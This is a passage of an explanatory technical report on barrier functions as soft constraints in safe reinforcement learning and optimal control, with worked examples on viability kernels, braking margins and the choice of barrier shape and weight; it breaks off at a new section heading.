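# Barrier functions as soft constraints in safe reinforcement learning and dynamic programming

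## Reinforcement learning, dynamic programming and what a barrier function is

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making a sequence of decisions when each decision changes the situation for the next. A program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts how it acts to improve its scores over time. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman and his coworkers pioneered in the 1950s, supplies the mathematics. It breaks a long sequence of decisions into single steps by assigning each situation the highest total score still obtainable from it.

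Neither reinforcement learning nor dynamic programming has a built-in notion of a forbidden situation. A robot arm that minimises travel time will swing through the space where a person is standing if its objective does not account for people. Safe reinforcement learning deals with requirements to avoid such situations. One of its simpler tools is the barrier function, a cost that rises steeply, and in principle without limit, as the system nears a state it must avoid. No rule forbids the state, but the cost near it is so high that a controller that minimises total cost stays away, provided it actually finds the minimum.

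### States, actions and costs

The state, $x$, is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. It must include everything about the past that affects the future. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a robot model that records position but not velocity. Two robots at the same position can have quite different futures if one is at rest and the other is moving fast, so position alone is not a state. Velocity matters for safety because distance to a wall alone does not determine whether the robot can still stop. The action, $u$, is whatever the controller can set, such as a force or a steering angle. A policy assigns an action to every state or, in many learning methods, a probability to every action in each state.

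In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a reward after each action and the agent maximises the sum of these rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and use costs instead of rewards. A cost is a reward with its sign changed, so a barrier is added to the cost being minimised in control papers and subtracted from the reward in deep reinforcement learning papers, where neural networks are trained to maximise reward. The running cost $\ell(x,u)$ is the cost per step, or per unit of time, of being in state $x$ and taking action $u$.

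Most learning methods also discount future costs, multiplying a cost $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with steps of a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A collision ten seconds away is then weighted by $0.95^{100}$, or roughly 0.6% of its full cost. Discounting also keeps an infinite sum of costs finite if the cost at each step is bounded, but an unbounded barrier does not meet that condition.

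The value function $V(x)$ is the total future cost from state $x$ under a given policy. Unless stated otherwise, that policy is the best one available.

### The Bellman equation in discrete and continuous time

Suppose time runs in steps and the action $u$ takes the system from state $x$ to state $F(x,u)$. The best total cost then satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(x) = \min_u \left\{ \ell(x,u) + \gamma\, V(F(x,u)) \right\}$$

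The first term in the braces is the cost of the current step, and the second is the discounted lowest cost from the next state onward. If chance affects the next state, the average of $V$ over the possible next states replaces $V(F(x,u))$. Since $V$ appears on both sides, we can solve for it by putting a guess into the right-hand side, computing the left, and repeating with the result. For a finite set of states and $\gamma$ below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as Murphy explains, so the guesses converge to the true value function. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the minimum.

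A good controller minimizes present and future costs together, so it may accept a higher cost now to reach a better state later. For the same reason, in Lee's account, a large penalty on an undesirable final state raises the value of nearby states one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. A barrier term in the running cost has the same effect, so it can change the best action well before the system nears the boundary.

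Physical systems move continuously, and much of the theory of barriers assumes dynamics of the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, $f(x)$ is the motion under zero input, and $g(x)$ describes how the input acts on each part of the state. Applying the Bellman equation over a very short interval and letting the interval shrink to zero gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

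$$\rho V(x) = \min_u \left\{ \ell(x,u) + \nabla V(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \right\}$$

Here $\rho$ is the discount rate, and a time step of length $\Delta t$ has discount factor $\gamma = e^{-\rho \Delta t}$. The gradient $\nabla V(x)$ gives the rate at which the remaining cost changes with each coordinate of the state, so its product with the velocity is the rate at which the remaining cost changes as the system moves. *Approximate Optimal Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2020) uses the undiscounted version, in which the left-hand side is zero. Under the best action, the remaining cost then falls at the same rate as the running cost accumulates.

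For example, suppose a controller directly sets the speed of a cart on a straight track, so that $\dot{x} = u$, where $x$ is the cart's position relative to the centre. The running cost $x^2 + u^2$ penalises distance from the centre and speed. Without discounting, $V(x) = x^2$ solves the equation and the best action is $u = -x$, which moves the cart towards the centre at a speed equal to its distance from it. With $\rho = 1$, the solution is about $0.618x^2$ and the best action is about $-0.618x$. The discounted controller returns the cart more slowly because the future cost of being off-centre counts for less.

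The equation assumes that $V$ has a gradient everywhere, but $V$ often lacks one at some points. In Lee's example, $V$ is the shortest time to reach the origin at a top speed of 1. This is $|x|$, which has a corner at the origin. Corners also appear where two routes around an obstacle are equally good, which is fairly common in safety problems. Mathematicians handle corners with a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, in which the equation is tested on smooth functions that touch $V$ from above or below.

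### When exact solution is impractical

Few systems are as easy to solve as the cart. The direct numerical approach stores $V$ on a grid of states, which quickly becomes too large for any computer as coordinates are added. In Lee's example, with 101 points per coordinate, two coordinates need 10,201 values and six need more than a trillion, which take several terabytes. A robot arm has at least two state variables per joint, so an arm with three joints already needs a grid that large. Approximate dynamic programming replaces the grid with a formula, such as a weighted sum of chosen functions or a neural network, and fits its weights to samples. This sacrifices some coverage, exactness or guarantees.

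Many of these methods use an actor–critic arrangement, with one fitted formula for the value function (the critic) and another for the policy (the actor). After each step the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, $\ell(x,u) + \gamma V(x^{+}) - V(x)$, where $x^{+}$ is the next state. A positive error means that the step was costlier than the critic's estimate. The algorithm then adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the error and uses the error as feedback to improve the actor, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes. This resembles policy iteration, an older scheme that alternates between finding the full cost of the current policy and improving the policy against that cost. In continuous time, evaluating the policy is the easier half. *Bridging Continuous-time LQR and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the equation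 for a fixed policy is linear in the gradient of $V$, whereas the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is nonlinear. To extend a theorem about the exact $V$ to a fitted critic, one must also bound the error of the fit.

### Three things called a barrier

The word "barrier" has three meanings in this literature, and papers on safe learning often use two of them at once. All three start from a safe set, which contains the states that the safety requirement allows, and a margin $h(x)$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If the cart's track ends at $-1$ and $1$, a suitable margin is $h(x) = 1 - x^2$. The sign is a convention, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines the safe set as the states where $h$ is at most zero, which reverses the inequalities below.

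**The penalty of interior-point optimisation.** To minimise a cost subject to $h(x) \ge 0$, an interior-point solver replaces the constraint with a term $\mu B(x)$ added to the cost. The barrier function $B$, usually $-\log h(x)$ or $1/h(x)$, grows without limit as $h(x)$ falls to zero, and the barrier weight $\mu$ sets how much the term counts. In an exercise of Lee's, the task is to minimise $x$ subject to $x \ge 0$, so the answer is 0. The barrier version, $x - \mu \log x$, has its minimum at $x = \mu$, which is strictly inside the allowed region and approaches the true answer as $\mu$ shrinks to zero.

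A barrier keeps the solution inside the constraint at some loss of performance, whereas an ordinary penalty, which applies only when the constraint is violated, allows some violation. In another of Lee's exercises, the objective is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ plus a penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}(x-1)^2$ for missing the required value $x = 1$. The minimum is at $x = c/(1+c)$, which is less than 1 for every finite $c$.

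In a control problem, the barrier is added to the running cost, which becomes $\ell(x,u) + \mu B(x)$. For the cart, $1/h$ is about 1.3 at $x = 0.5$, 5.3 at $x = 0.9$ and 50 at $x = 0.99$. The added cost hardly varies near the middle of the track and rises quickly near the ends.

A **barrier certificate** is a proof that a system whose controller is already fixed never leaves a set, a property called forward invariance. It involves no cost function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Provided the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, the system stays in the safe set if and only if $\dot{h} \ge 0$ at every boundary point, so wherever the margin is zero, the motion must not reduce it. Researchers verifying complex systems in the 2000s arrived at closely related conditions and borrowed the word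 "barrier" from optimisation. Their certificate is a function that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe ones, and never increasing along the motion. For the cart under $u = -x$, the function $-h$ works, since $\dot{h} = -2x\dot{x} = 2x^2$ is never negative and $-h$ therefore never increases.

**The control barrier function.** Once the controller is open to choice, requiring $\dot{h} \ge 0$ everywhere would be far too strict. The cart could never move outwards, not even from $x = 0.1$. The modern definition lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. A function $h$ is a control barrier function if at every state some permitted action satisfies

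$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left-hand side is $\dot{h}$, the rate at which the margin changes under action $u$. On the right, $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, chosen by the designer. With the simple choice $\alpha(r) = r$, the condition on the cart for $x$ above zero becomes $u \le (1-x^2)/(2x)$. The cart may move outwards at up to 0.75 when $x = 0.5$, at up to about 0.11 when $x = 0.9$, and not at all at the end of the track. Ames and colleagues give a theorem that, under the same condition on the gradient, any Lipschitz continuous controller (one without jumps or infinitely steep changes) that satisfies the inequality at every state makes the safe set forward invariant. If noise or model error pushes the system outside, $h$ is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so $h$ must increase and the system moves back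 towards the safe set.

Safety filters use this inequality to restrict actions, whereas the penalty $\mu B(x)$ leaves every action available and changes which ones are best. The term "barrier function" is used for both approaches, partly for historical reasons. The first control barrier functions were built from functions that go to infinity at the boundary, like the optimiser's penalty. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) distinguishes these "reciprocal" functions from "zeroing" functions, which go to zero at the boundary, as $h$ does. Zeroing functions have since become the usual choice because they still make sense outside the safe set. Another advantage is that if a model error makes the condition impossible to satisfy, the state can cross the boundary without the control input growing without bound, as *Robustness of Control Barrier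 Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) observes.

A paper's title is a poor guide to how it uses a barrier function. Cohen and Belta's title includes "Control Barrier Functions", but their method adds to the running cost a term that goes to infinity at the boundary. They chose this partly because the usual filter solves a small optimisation problem for the current state only, and may let the system come so close to the boundary that the problem no longer has a solution. Readers can tell how a paper uses a barrier by checking whether it appears in the objective or among the conditions on the action.

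### Soft and hard constraints

Suppose a warehouse robot's shortest route passes through a strip of floor where people work, and going round takes eight seconds longer. A soft constraint adds a penalty for entering the strip, and the robot minimises travel time plus the penalty. If the penalty is equivalent to five seconds, the robot drives through the strip, but if it is equivalent to ten, the robot goes round. A hard constraint forbids entering the strip, so the robot goes round however long the detour is. If the only way to the parcel leads through the strip, the problem has no solution.

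Lee makes the same distinction for grid computations. A large finite cost on forbidden states only approximates a prohibition. To make collisions impossible, the program should reject every action whose path crosses an obstacle. It should check the whole path, because a long time step can jump from one side of an obstacle to the other.

A hard constraint can still allow some violations. A common formulation in safe reinforcement learning caps the expected total of some safety cost. This constraint is hard in that it rules out policies that exceed the cap, but a policy within the cap can still violate the safety requirement on some runs. Kushwaha and Biron distinguish this type of constraint from one that must hold at every step and from one that must hold throughout a run with at least a stated probability.

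A barrier in the running cost is an unusual soft constraint because its penalty grows without bound near the constraint boundary. The controller mostly trades distance from the boundary against task performance, so it will cut its margin from 0.3 to 0.2 if performance improves enough. Whether the growing penalty also prevents crossing depends on how it accumulates over time and on whether the controller minimises the total cost exactly or only approximately.

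In the introduction to *Safe Dynamic Programming*, a theoretical paper, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) call this use of a barrier "pragmatic". They are describing a method published by Zahra Marvi and Bahare Kiumarsi in 2020, in which safety comes from a barrier function "which serves as a soft constraint to the system". They contrast it with work in which a supervisor blocks actions that would lead into unsafe regions. The introduction does not explain "pragmatic", but the reason is probably that adding a term to the running cost leaves the form of the Bellman and Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations unchanged, so a designer can keep the usual approximate methods. Wisniewski and Bujorianu's own approach limits the probability of reaching a forbidden state before the target, and for this they had to build a constrained theory with a separate function for the probability of failure.

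## Stating the safety requirement and finding the states that can still be kept safe

Before choosing a barrier, a designer has to decide what "safe" means: no violation at any time, a limit on the probability of any violation during a run, or a limit on the expected total violation per run. A controller that meets one of these requirements can fail another badly.

Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and each step outside the safe set costs 1. With one controller, the cost is 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining run, where the system is outside the set throughout. The mean cost is 10, which meets a limit of 25. This controller also meets a 5% limit on the probability of a violation, but not a 0.5% limit. A second controller spends 20 steps outside the set in every run. Its mean cost of 20 also meets the limit of 25, although every run has violations.

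In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) applied a cost limit of 25 to trained controllers in simulated navigation. On one task, a standard deep learning algorithm that caps expected total cost had an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139.

The difference may not show in average reward either. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but about a third of runs under the second do more than 5 units of damage.

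### How the requirements relate

The probability of at least one violation in a run is at most the expected number of violating steps, because every run with a violation contains at least one such step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to turn a limit on expected violations into a limit on the probability of any violation. For example, capping the expected number at 0.01 per run keeps that probability at or below 1%, but a cap of 25 gives no useful limit because no probability exceeds 1.

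Capping the expected count is often too strict. A controller that fails in one run out of 1,000, but then stays outside for 100 steps, has an expected count of 0.1, which breaks the 0.01 cap even though its failure probability is only 0.1%. Discounting causes the opposite problem, because late violations count for so little that the total can be tiny even when failure is likely. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a suitable cost, a cap on expected cost can imply a limit on failure probability, but the two are not equivalent.

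A probability of failure must also be stated for a specific time span. If the chance of failure is 0.1% at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 63%.

The designer must also decide when the requirement starts to apply. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that aim for safety once learning has converged from those that aim for it during training as well. Violations during training may not matter for a controller that learns in a simulator, but they do for a robot learning next to people. Guarantees for the training period usually come with conditions. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps the violation below a level that depends on the bias of its estimates and the number of runs per update. They acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions.

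Papers label these requirements inconsistently. *Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Bouvier, 2024) counts even a cap on expected total cost as a soft constraint, because such a cap only encourages the policy to avoid violations.

A barrier depends on the margin $h(x)$ at each moment, so it most naturally fits the requirement that $h(x) \ge 0$ at all times. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, usually no controller can guarantee this, and the designer has to state an acceptable probability of failure instead.

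### The viability kernel

Even without disturbances, a controller may be unable to meet the safety requirement from its starting state. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five possible states. State 5 is a crash. From states 1, 2 and 3, the ship can act so that it never crashes. In state 4 the ship has not yet crashed, but every action leads to a crash.

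The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever:

$$\mathcal{K} = \{x : \text{some policy keeps } h(x(t)) \ge 0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0, \text{ starting from } x(0) = x\}$$

For the spaceship, $\mathcal{K}$ is $\{1,2,3\}$. State 3 is viable because the ship can still avoid crashing from there, even though it can no longer reach states 1 and 2. Once a system leaves the kernel, it fails within a finite time whatever the controller does. Massiani, Heim and colleagues point out in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that this is why it is not enough to forbid failure one step at a time. A rule that only forbids moving to state 5 would allow the ship to move to state 4, where the rule would forbid every action.

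For a finite set of states and actions, *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) finds the kernel by trimming. The procedure starts with every action that does not fail immediately, removes those that lead to a state with no remaining action, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. In the spaceship example, state 4 drops out at the start. States 1, 2 and 3 each keep an action that leads to one of these three states, so the procedure stops.

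Random systems need a modified definition. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that some policy avoid failure with probability 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a probability of $1-\delta$ over a finite number of steps, which is easier to satisfy in a noisy system. Papers also use the word "safe" differently. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) uses it only for states in the kernel and calls states like the spaceship's state 4 "irrecoverable". Its example of an irrecoverable state is a fast car on a slippery road that will hit an obstacle even under full braking.

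### The braking example

A car is driving at $v = 10$ m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a = 5$ m/s². It needs $v^2/(2a) = 10$ m to stop, so at 8 m from the wall it is outside the kernel. Even under full braking, it hits the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s, and no choice of barrier or barrier weight can prevent the collision.

The obvious margin, the distance to the wall $h = d$, ignores the car's speed. At 8 m, the barrier $1/h$ is 1/8 whether the car is moving or parked. As the car brakes, the barrier reaches 1 only when the car is 1 m from the wall, 0.2 seconds before impact. A controller with the exact value function would account for the danger earlier, but a learner with a rough critic or a steep discount gets almost no warning from a barrier value of 1/8.

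Subtracting the stopping distance repairs the margin:

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 8 m the new margin is $8 - 10 = -2$, so the car is two metres short of the room it needs. At 12 m and the same speed, the margin is 2 and the barrier is 1/2, compared with 1/12 for a parked car. The barrier now goes to infinity at 10 m, where the car can only just stop. At shorter distances the margin is negative, and the formula $1/h$ wrongly lowers the total cost that the program minimises. For example, a margin of −2 adds −1/2. The program has to treat the cost as infinite there or use a barrier designed for negative margins.

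If touching the wall at zero speed counts as safe, the states with $h(d,v) \ge 0$ are exactly the viability kernel for a car moving towards the wall. For a car moving away, the margin should be the distance alone, since its speed won't cause a collision.

The same problem affects any position limit on a system steered by acceleration. Braking changes the speed at once, but the distance only later. In the control barrier function inequality, the rate of change of $d$ is $-v$, which does not contain the braking force, so the inequality either holds or fails whatever the driver does. With the corrected margin and braking at rate $b$, the rate of change is

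$$\dot{h} = -v\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

Full braking holds the margin constant, while coasting at 10 m/s reduces it by 10 m per second, so the action now affects the margin immediately.

Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, derive the general version. In this report's sign convention, they replace $h$ with $h - \dot{h}^2/(2a)$ whenever $h$ is decreasing, where $a$ is an acceleration away from the boundary that the controller can produce everywhere in the safe set. If part of the road is icy, the designer has to use the braking rate on ice for the whole road or work out a more detailed formula.

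### Why limited actuators shrink the kernel

If the car could brake at only 2.5 m/s², it would need 20 m to stop. The safe set would stay the same, but the kernel would no longer include any state between 10 and 20 m from the wall at that speed.

*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives a smaller example, $\dot{x} = x + u$, where $u$ must lie between −1 and 1 and the safe set is $x \le 2$. At $x = 2$, even $u = -1$ leaves $\dot{x} = 1$, so the system crosses the boundary. The kernel is $x \le 1$, because above 1 the drift exceeds the strongest available input. If $u$ had to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the kernel would shrink to $x \le 0.5$.

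Including speed in the margin does not guarantee that the limits are respected. Agrawal and Panagou also study a car that must follow another at a distance $d$ of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed $v$, so the margin is $h = d - 1.8v$. With braking capped at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, no controller can keep this margin nonnegative in every case. If drag is ignored, the margin shrinks even under full braking whenever the car is closing on the one ahead at more than about 4.4 m/s. They remove the states where some permitted input could reduce the margin too quickly, then apply the same test to the new boundary. If the construction succeeds after enough rounds, a permitted input can always keep the system in the remaining set.

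### What to do when the kernel is unknown

Few systems have a stopping distance as simple as the car's, but a designer does not need the whole kernel. Any smaller set will do if some policy can keep the system inside it, though it leaves out some states that could also be kept safe.

The simplest approach is to assume pessimistic physics. If the car might brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, the designer subtracts a braking distance of 16.7 m instead of 10 m at a speed of 10 m/s. A reaction delay of 0.2 seconds adds another 2 m. A fixed buffer is not a substitute, because subtracting one metre from the distance still gives the car at 8 m a margin of 7 m, even though it can no longer stop in time.

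Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, use a more systematic method based on a backup controller. The designer first finds a small set of states in which this controller can keep the system forever. The method then adds every state from which the controller reaches that set within a chosen prediction time without violating the safety requirement. For the car, the backup controller brakes fully, and the small set contains the states where the car is stopped in front of the wall. A prediction time of two seconds covers speeds up to 10 m/s. With one second, the method would exclude any speed above 5 m/s, even 100 m from the wall. Programs usually check the predicted path only at separate times, which can weaken the guarantee.

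**Reachability computation** aims at the kernel itself. It replaces the sum of costs in the Bellman equation with the smallest margin the system will ever have:

$$W(x) = \min\left\{h(x),\ \max_u W(F(x,u))\right\}$$

The computation starts with $W = h$ and repeats the update. After enough passes, the states with $W(x) \ge 0$ form the kernel. For the car with $h = d$, the result is $d - v^2/(2a)$, the corrected margin we found by hand. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance at each step.

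On a grid, this computation has the same limitation as other dynamic programming problems: the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Lee notes that the number of candidate actions to search also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Neural networks can handle considerably more dimensions, and Feng and colleagues report accurate results on test problems with up to 80. Their training gives extra weight to states that the network labels safe but that fail in simulation, because these are the dangerous errors.

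Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, limits the damage from approximation errors in another way. The value $W$ is never larger than the present margin, so his networks learn only the nonnegative amount to subtract from that margin. In the car example, that amount is the stopping distance. A state inside a known obstacle can therefore never be classified as safe, however poor the fit. But a network that underestimates the stopping distance will still classify a car as safe when it cannot stop in time. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes more generally that safe sets from such learned methods are approximate and carry no formal guarantee.

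Data can replace a model of the system when finding states that can be kept safe, but proving that they can be kept safe still requires assumptions. *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) combines recorded transitions with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how differently two nearby states can behave. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes a known initial safe set and enlarges it as new data rule out possible models of the system. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains classifiers on recorded data to recognise states that can remain safe for progressively longer periods.

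Tan and colleagues learn the kernel from an ordinary value function. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step without a violation, and the run ends at the first violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state in the kernel has a value of 100, while a state doomed to fail within 10 steps has a value of at most 9.6. The threshold of 50 used in their experiments easily separates the two. However, a doomed state that could survive for about 70 steps or more would be wrongly counted as part of the kernel, so the method depends on failures following fairly soon after they become unavoidable.

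In a test on balancing a pole on a moving cart, a plain network kept the pole up for an average of 493 steps out of 500, but the margin derived from its value function met the conditions for a control barrier function at only 48% of sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values raised this to 75%. A designer who plans to use a learned margin in a barrier therefore has to test the margin itself, because good task performance is weak evidence that the margin is correct.

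## Choosing the shape and weight of the barrier

After choosing a margin $h$, a designer must also choose the barrier's shape, meaning how steeply its cost rises as the margin shrinks, and its weight $\mu$. The table lists the common shapes. The slope is the change in cost per unit of margin, and it is negative because the cost falls as the margin grows.

| Barrier | Cost | Slope | Slope at $h = 0.1$ | Cost at $h = 0$ |
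|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $-\ln h$ | $-1/h$ | −10 | infinite |
| Inverse | $1/h$ | $-1/h^2$ | −100 | infinite |
| Inverse-square | $1/h^2$ | $-2/h^3$ | −2,000 | infinite |
| Exponential, $k = 10$ | $e^{-kh}$ | $-k e^{-kh}$ | −3.7 | 1 |
| Bounded inverse, $a = 0.1$ | $1/(h+a)$ | $-1/(h+a)^2$ | −25 | 10 |
| Relaxed logarithmic, $\delta = 0.1$ | $-\ln h$ if $h > \delta$, otherwise $\tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac{h-2\delta}{\delta}\right)^2 - 1\right] - \ln\delta$ | $-1/h$ if $h > \delta$, otherwise $(h-2\delta)/\delta^2$ | −10 | 3.8 |

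The first three grow without limit at the boundary. The other three stay finite there, so a program can still compute a cost when the system has left the safe set.

### Logarithmic and inverse barriers

*Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (Forsgren, Gill and Wright, 2002) describes the logarithmic barrier as by far the most common in optimisation and traces it back to 1955. As the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithmic barrier only doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, while the inverse barrier grows tenfold.

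The units of the margin also matter less. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres subtracts a constant from the logarithmic barrier and leaves its slope with respect to the state unchanged. The same switch makes the inverse barrier 100 times weaker and the inverse-square barrier 10,000 times weaker, so the designer has to reset $\mu$. (In reinforcement learning the constant can still matter if some runs end early, because a longer run collects more of it.)

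The main drawback of the logarithmic barrier $-\ln h$ is that it is negative for margins above 1 and keeps falling as the margin grows. Forsgren and colleagues repeat Powell's example of minimising $-1/(x^2+1)$ subject to $x \ge 1$, which has its solution at $x = 1$. Adding the term $-\mu\ln(x-1)$ leaves the total with no minimum, because far from the limit the task cost is almost flat while the barrier keeps falling. A robot in open space with a logarithmic barrier on its distance from an obstacle has the same incentive to keep driving away, unless its task cost grows fast enough to offset the falling barrier.

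The inverse barrier avoids this because it is positive throughout the safe set and fades to zero far from the boundary. The total penalty for reaching the boundary at a steady speed is also infinite under the inverse barrier, but finite under the logarithmic one. The inverse-square barrier concentrates the penalty even closer to the boundary. If the designer weights the inverse and inverse-square barriers to give the same penalty at a margin of 0.1, then at 0.5 the inverse barrier's penalty is a fifth of that and the inverse-square barrier's is a twenty-fifth.

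### How the weight sets the margin

A problem with one variable and no dynamics shows what the weight does. The task is to minimise $(x-2)^2$ with $x$ at most 1. The task alone would choose $x = 2$, so the best allowed answer is $x = 1$, with a cost of 1. The margin is $1-x$, and the barrier version minimises

$$(x-2)^2 - \mu\ln(1-x)$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so $2(x-2) + \mu/(1-x) = 0$. Writing $d = 1-x$ for the distance left to the limit turns this into $2d^2 + 2d = \mu$, whose positive solution is

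$$d = \frac{-1+\sqrt{1+2\mu}}{2}$$

| Weight $\mu$ | Distance left | Task cost | Curvature at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 1.87 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 1.10 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.01 | 406 |

The curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes around the minimum, is the second derivative of the total, $2 + \mu/d^2$. With $\mu = 1$, the solution stays well clear of the limit, but its cost is 87% higher than necessary. With $\mu = 0.01$, the excess cost is only 1%, but there is almost no room for error, and the curvature at the solution is about 43 times as large as with $\mu = 1$.

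For a small margin, the designer can estimate the weight by multiplying the desired margin by the rate at which the task cost falls at the limit. In this example, that rate is 2 per unit of $x$. The barrier term rises at a rate of $\mu/d$, where $d$ is the distance to the limit, and the total cost is lowest where the two rates are equal. A margin of 0.05 therefore needs a weight of about $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$, and the exact margin with that weight is 0.048.

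The rule implies that one weight produces different margins at different limits. If the task pulls ten times harder towards one limit than another, the margin there is about a tenth as large, so the margin is smallest where the pull is strongest. Separate weights can correct this. When the task's own optimum lies exactly at the limit, the task has no pull there, and the margin shrinks much more slowly as the weight decreases. Forsgren and colleagues show this by minimizing $\tfrac12x^2$ subject to $x \ge 0$, where the margin is $\sqrt{\mu}$, or 0.1 for a weight of 0.01.

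The same weight produces a different distance from the boundary with each barrier shape. With $\mu = 0.01$ in the worked example, the distance is 0.005 for the logarithmic barrier, 0.068 for the inverse and 0.203 for the inverse-square. A fair comparison therefore requires adjusting the weights until all three distances are equal. At a distance of 0.05, the curvature is 44 for the logarithmic barrier, 86 for the inverse and 128 for the inverse-square. The logarithmic barrier has the least curvature for a given distance, which is a good reason to start with it when the safe set is bounded.

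### Barriers that stay finite

A gust of wind or a bad sensor reading can put the measured state outside the safe set, where an unbounded barrier has no usable value. Finite barriers avoid this problem, but their penalty can be too small to keep the system inside the safe set.

In the worked example, a finite barrier keeps the solution at or inside the limit only if the barrier's weighted slope there is at least 2, the size of the task objective's slope at that point. With the constants in the first table, this requires a weight of at least 0.2 for the exponential barrier, 0.02 for the bounded inverse and 0.1 for the relaxed logarithm. With a weight of 0.01, the solution crosses the limit under all three, reaching $x = 1.27$, $1.03$ and $1.60$ respectively. In a control problem, the required size of a finite penalty also depends on how long a violation lasts and what the controller gains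 from it.

The exponential barrier is easy to program because one smooth formula covers every state. Raising $k$ confines the penalty to a narrower band inside the limit and makes it rise more steeply beyond the limit.

The bounded inverse barrier has the same shape as $1/h$ but becomes infinite at $h = -a$ instead of $h = 0$. Cohen and Belta use it in the formulas they fit for the value function and policy, but keep the unbounded barrier in the running cost. The bounded barrier is negative when $h < -a$, just as $1/h$ is when $h < 0$, so a program that can reach such states needs a separate rule for them.

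The relaxed logarithmic barrier has no such hole. It is an ordinary logarithm for margins down to $\delta$ and, below that, a quadratic that matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at $\delta$. Feller and Ebenbauer (2015), in *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems*, study it in controllers that plan a few steps ahead, apply the first action and then plan again. If the solution of the original barrier problem keeps all its margins at or above $\delta$, the relaxed problem has the same solution. In the worked example with $\mu = 0.01$, any $\delta$ up to about 0.005 therefore gives the original solution. At $\delta = 0.1$ the quadratic is far too weak, so the solution is at 1.60.

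Feller and Ebenbauer's alternative to the quadratic below $\delta$ is an exponential, $e^{1-h/\delta} - 1 - \ln\delta$, which rises faster outside the limit. For $\delta = 0.1$ and a state 0.5 outside, the quadratic penalty is about 26 and the exponential penalty about 405. In the worked example, replacing the quadratic with the exponential moves the solution from 1.60 back to 1.18, which still violates the limit.

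A relaxed barrier no longer automatically guarantees that the constraints hold, but Feller and Ebenbauer recover the guarantee for some starting states. Every term in their total cost is nonnegative, so no single barrier term can exceed the total. If the lowest total cost from a starting state is below the weighted height of the barrier at the boundary, the planned path cannot touch the boundary. They then show that, with a suitable cost on the final planned state, the total keeps falling as the controller runs, so later plans are safe too. A smaller $\delta$ raises the barrier's height at the boundary, which extends the guarantee to more starting states, but the height grows slowly. In the table's formula, cutting $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises it only from 3.8 to 8.4. The proof applies to linear systems and assumes exact minimisation at each step.

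### Penalties that charge only after a violation

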